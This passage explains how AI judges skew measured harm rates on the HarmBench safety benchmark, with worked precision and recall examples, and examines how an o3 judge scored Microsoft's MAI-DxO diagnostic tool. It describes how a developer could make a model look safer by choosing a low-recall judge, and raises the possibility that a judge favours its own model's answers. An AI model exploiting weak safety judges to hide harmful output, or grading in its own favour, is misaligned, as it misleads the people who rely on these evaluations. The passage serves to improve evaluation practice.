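In June 2026, researchers compared four such judges with human majority votes on 596 answers from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. One judge was a classifier trained to detect harmful answers, and the other three were general chat models given grading instructions. They measured recall, the share of truly harmful answers that a judge flags, and precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. Recall equals specificity here because a harmful answer counts as a wrong one.

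The classifier had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it caught nearly every harmful answer but also raised false alarms. The general judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so the one with the lowest recall missed 94% of the harmful answers.

A judge's reported rate depends on both measures:

reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

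Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 300 of them truly harmful. The table shows what three judges would report. The general judges' precision and recall pairings are illustrative and combine values from either end of the study's ranges.

| Judge | Harmful answers caught, of 300 | Harmless answers flagged, of 700 | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated classifier (recall 0.974, precision 0.835) | 292 | 58 | 35% |
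| General judge (recall 0.65, precision 0.81) | 195 | 46 | 24% |
| General judge (recall 0.06, precision 0.94) | 18 | 1 | 2% |

A developer could therefore reduce its reported rate from 35% to 2% by changing only the judge. The judge that gave 24% missed 105 harmful answers, but its figure is only six points too low because its 46 false alarms partly offset those misses.

Evaluators could expose the worst judge quickly by reading answers it passed. It passed 981 answers, of which 282 were harmful, so a random sample of 50 would contain about 14 harmful ones. If they read only the answers it flagged, they would find it right 94% of the time and might conclude that it was an excellent judge.

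The study recommends that researchers report precision and recall on a human-labelled sample and correct the attack success rate for precision. This correction works well for the classifier, giving about 29% (35% × 0.835), close to the true 30%. But it would only change the worst judge's figure from 1.9% to 1.8%, because it removes false alarms without accounting for missed answers. Evaluators also need to divide by recall, which for this judge would recover the true 30%. Even if recall were known exactly, the margin of error from 1,000 answers would be about 13 points, because dividing by a recall of 0.06 magnifies chance variation, so it would be better to choose another judge.

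Another drawback of precision is that it changes with the share of harmful answers. In the example, the classifier flags 58 of 700 harmless answers, or about 8%. On a much safer model, with only 10 harmful answers in 1,000, it would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 82 harmless ones. The reported rate of harm would be 9% instead of 1%, and precision would fall from 0.835 to about 0.11. Evaluators should therefore publish the share of harmless answers that a judge flags, which is more likely to carry over to a model with a different rate of harm.

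Neither error rate is certain to hold on other data. The 596 answers came from a set made for validating HarmBench's classifier, which may overstate a dedicated classifier's accuracy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined judges across different target models, attack methods and kinds of harm, and found their accuracy often fell close to chance. A developer that tests a new model against a new kind of attack therefore needs people to label some of the model's answers to that attack.

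A judge's errors can also favor whoever reports the result. Low recall makes a model look safer than it is, which helps its developer, and false alarms inflate an attack's success rate, which helps a researcher who wants to show that the attack works. Before comparing two attack success rates, a reader should check that the same judge produced both.

### A claim that an AI system diagnoses better than doctors

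Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO in *Science* supports a different kind of claim, because each case has a known diagnosis. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the main results. The tool was right on 83% of the 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On cases from a US emergency department, the tool scored 80% and physicians 47%.

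박 does not describe how the researchers scored the diagnoses. In their 2025 preprint on the same 304 cases, Nori and colleagues used o3 as the judge, and the team's physicians disagreed with 5 of the 112 verdicts they checked. The table shows how far that procedure met each of the four checks.

| Check | Met? |
|---|---|
| Judge checked against people | Partly: physicians checked 112 verdicts, but they belonged to the research team |
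| Score corrected with human labels | No: the published accuracy was the share of cases the judge passed |
| Panel of different judges | No: o3 was the only judge |
| Objective oracle | Partly: the reference was a published diagnosis, but a model decided whether each answer matched it |

If the *Science* study used the same procedure, its main comparison could hold even if the judge made many errors. Five disagreements in 112 is 4.5%, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. Suppose the judge was wrong on 10% of the tool's diagnoses and 10% of the physicians', and every mistake favoured the tool. Correcting those mistakes would lower the tool's accuracy from 83% to 73% and raise that of physicians with references from 36% to 46%, leaving the tool 27 points ahead.

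This calculation assumes that the judge makes no more errors on physicians' answers than the 112 checks suggest. The assumption is worth testing because the tool ran on o3 in the preprint, and a judge may favour answers from its own model. The researchers could have independent physicians regrade equal numbers of the tool's and the doctors' diagnoses without knowing the source of each. They would also need to check some of the emergency cases, where the tool's lead is smaller and the same extreme assumption would cut it from 33 points to 13.

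The checks give much weaker support to a claim that the tool rarely makes a dangerous mistake. If the 112 diagnoses were a random sample and the tool was right on 80% of them, about 22 were wrong. If all five disagreements were wrong diagnoses that the judge had passed, the judge's false-positive rate would be 5 in 22, or 23%. If none were, the true rate could still be as high as 13%. To learn how often the tool misleads doctors, a hospital would need physicians to examine many more of the tool's wrong answers.

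The choice of physicians affects the comparison more than the judge's known errors do. Giving the physicians textbooks and internet search raised their accuracy by 14 points, about three times the rate at which the team's physicians disagreed with the judge. 박 reports criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that the participants were internists or general practitioners, although specialists or teams would usually handle such difficult cases. The phrase "more than twice as accurate" in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) fits the complex cases, where the ratio is 2.3 to 1 for physicians with references, but not the emergency cases, where it is 1.7 to 1.

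The evidence therefore supports the narrow claim that the tool identifies the published diagnosis in simulated cases more often than generalists working alone. A hospital deciding whether to buy it needs to know whether patients do better when their own doctors use it, which, as EconoTimes noted, the simulation did not establish. According to 박, Microsoft has started a clinical study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. That study could provide an objective check if it compares doctors who use the tool with doctors who do not, and follows patients until later tests confirm or rule out the diagnosis. If another model is the only grader of the tool's suggestions, the study will test the tool on more realistic cases but will not show whether patients do better.
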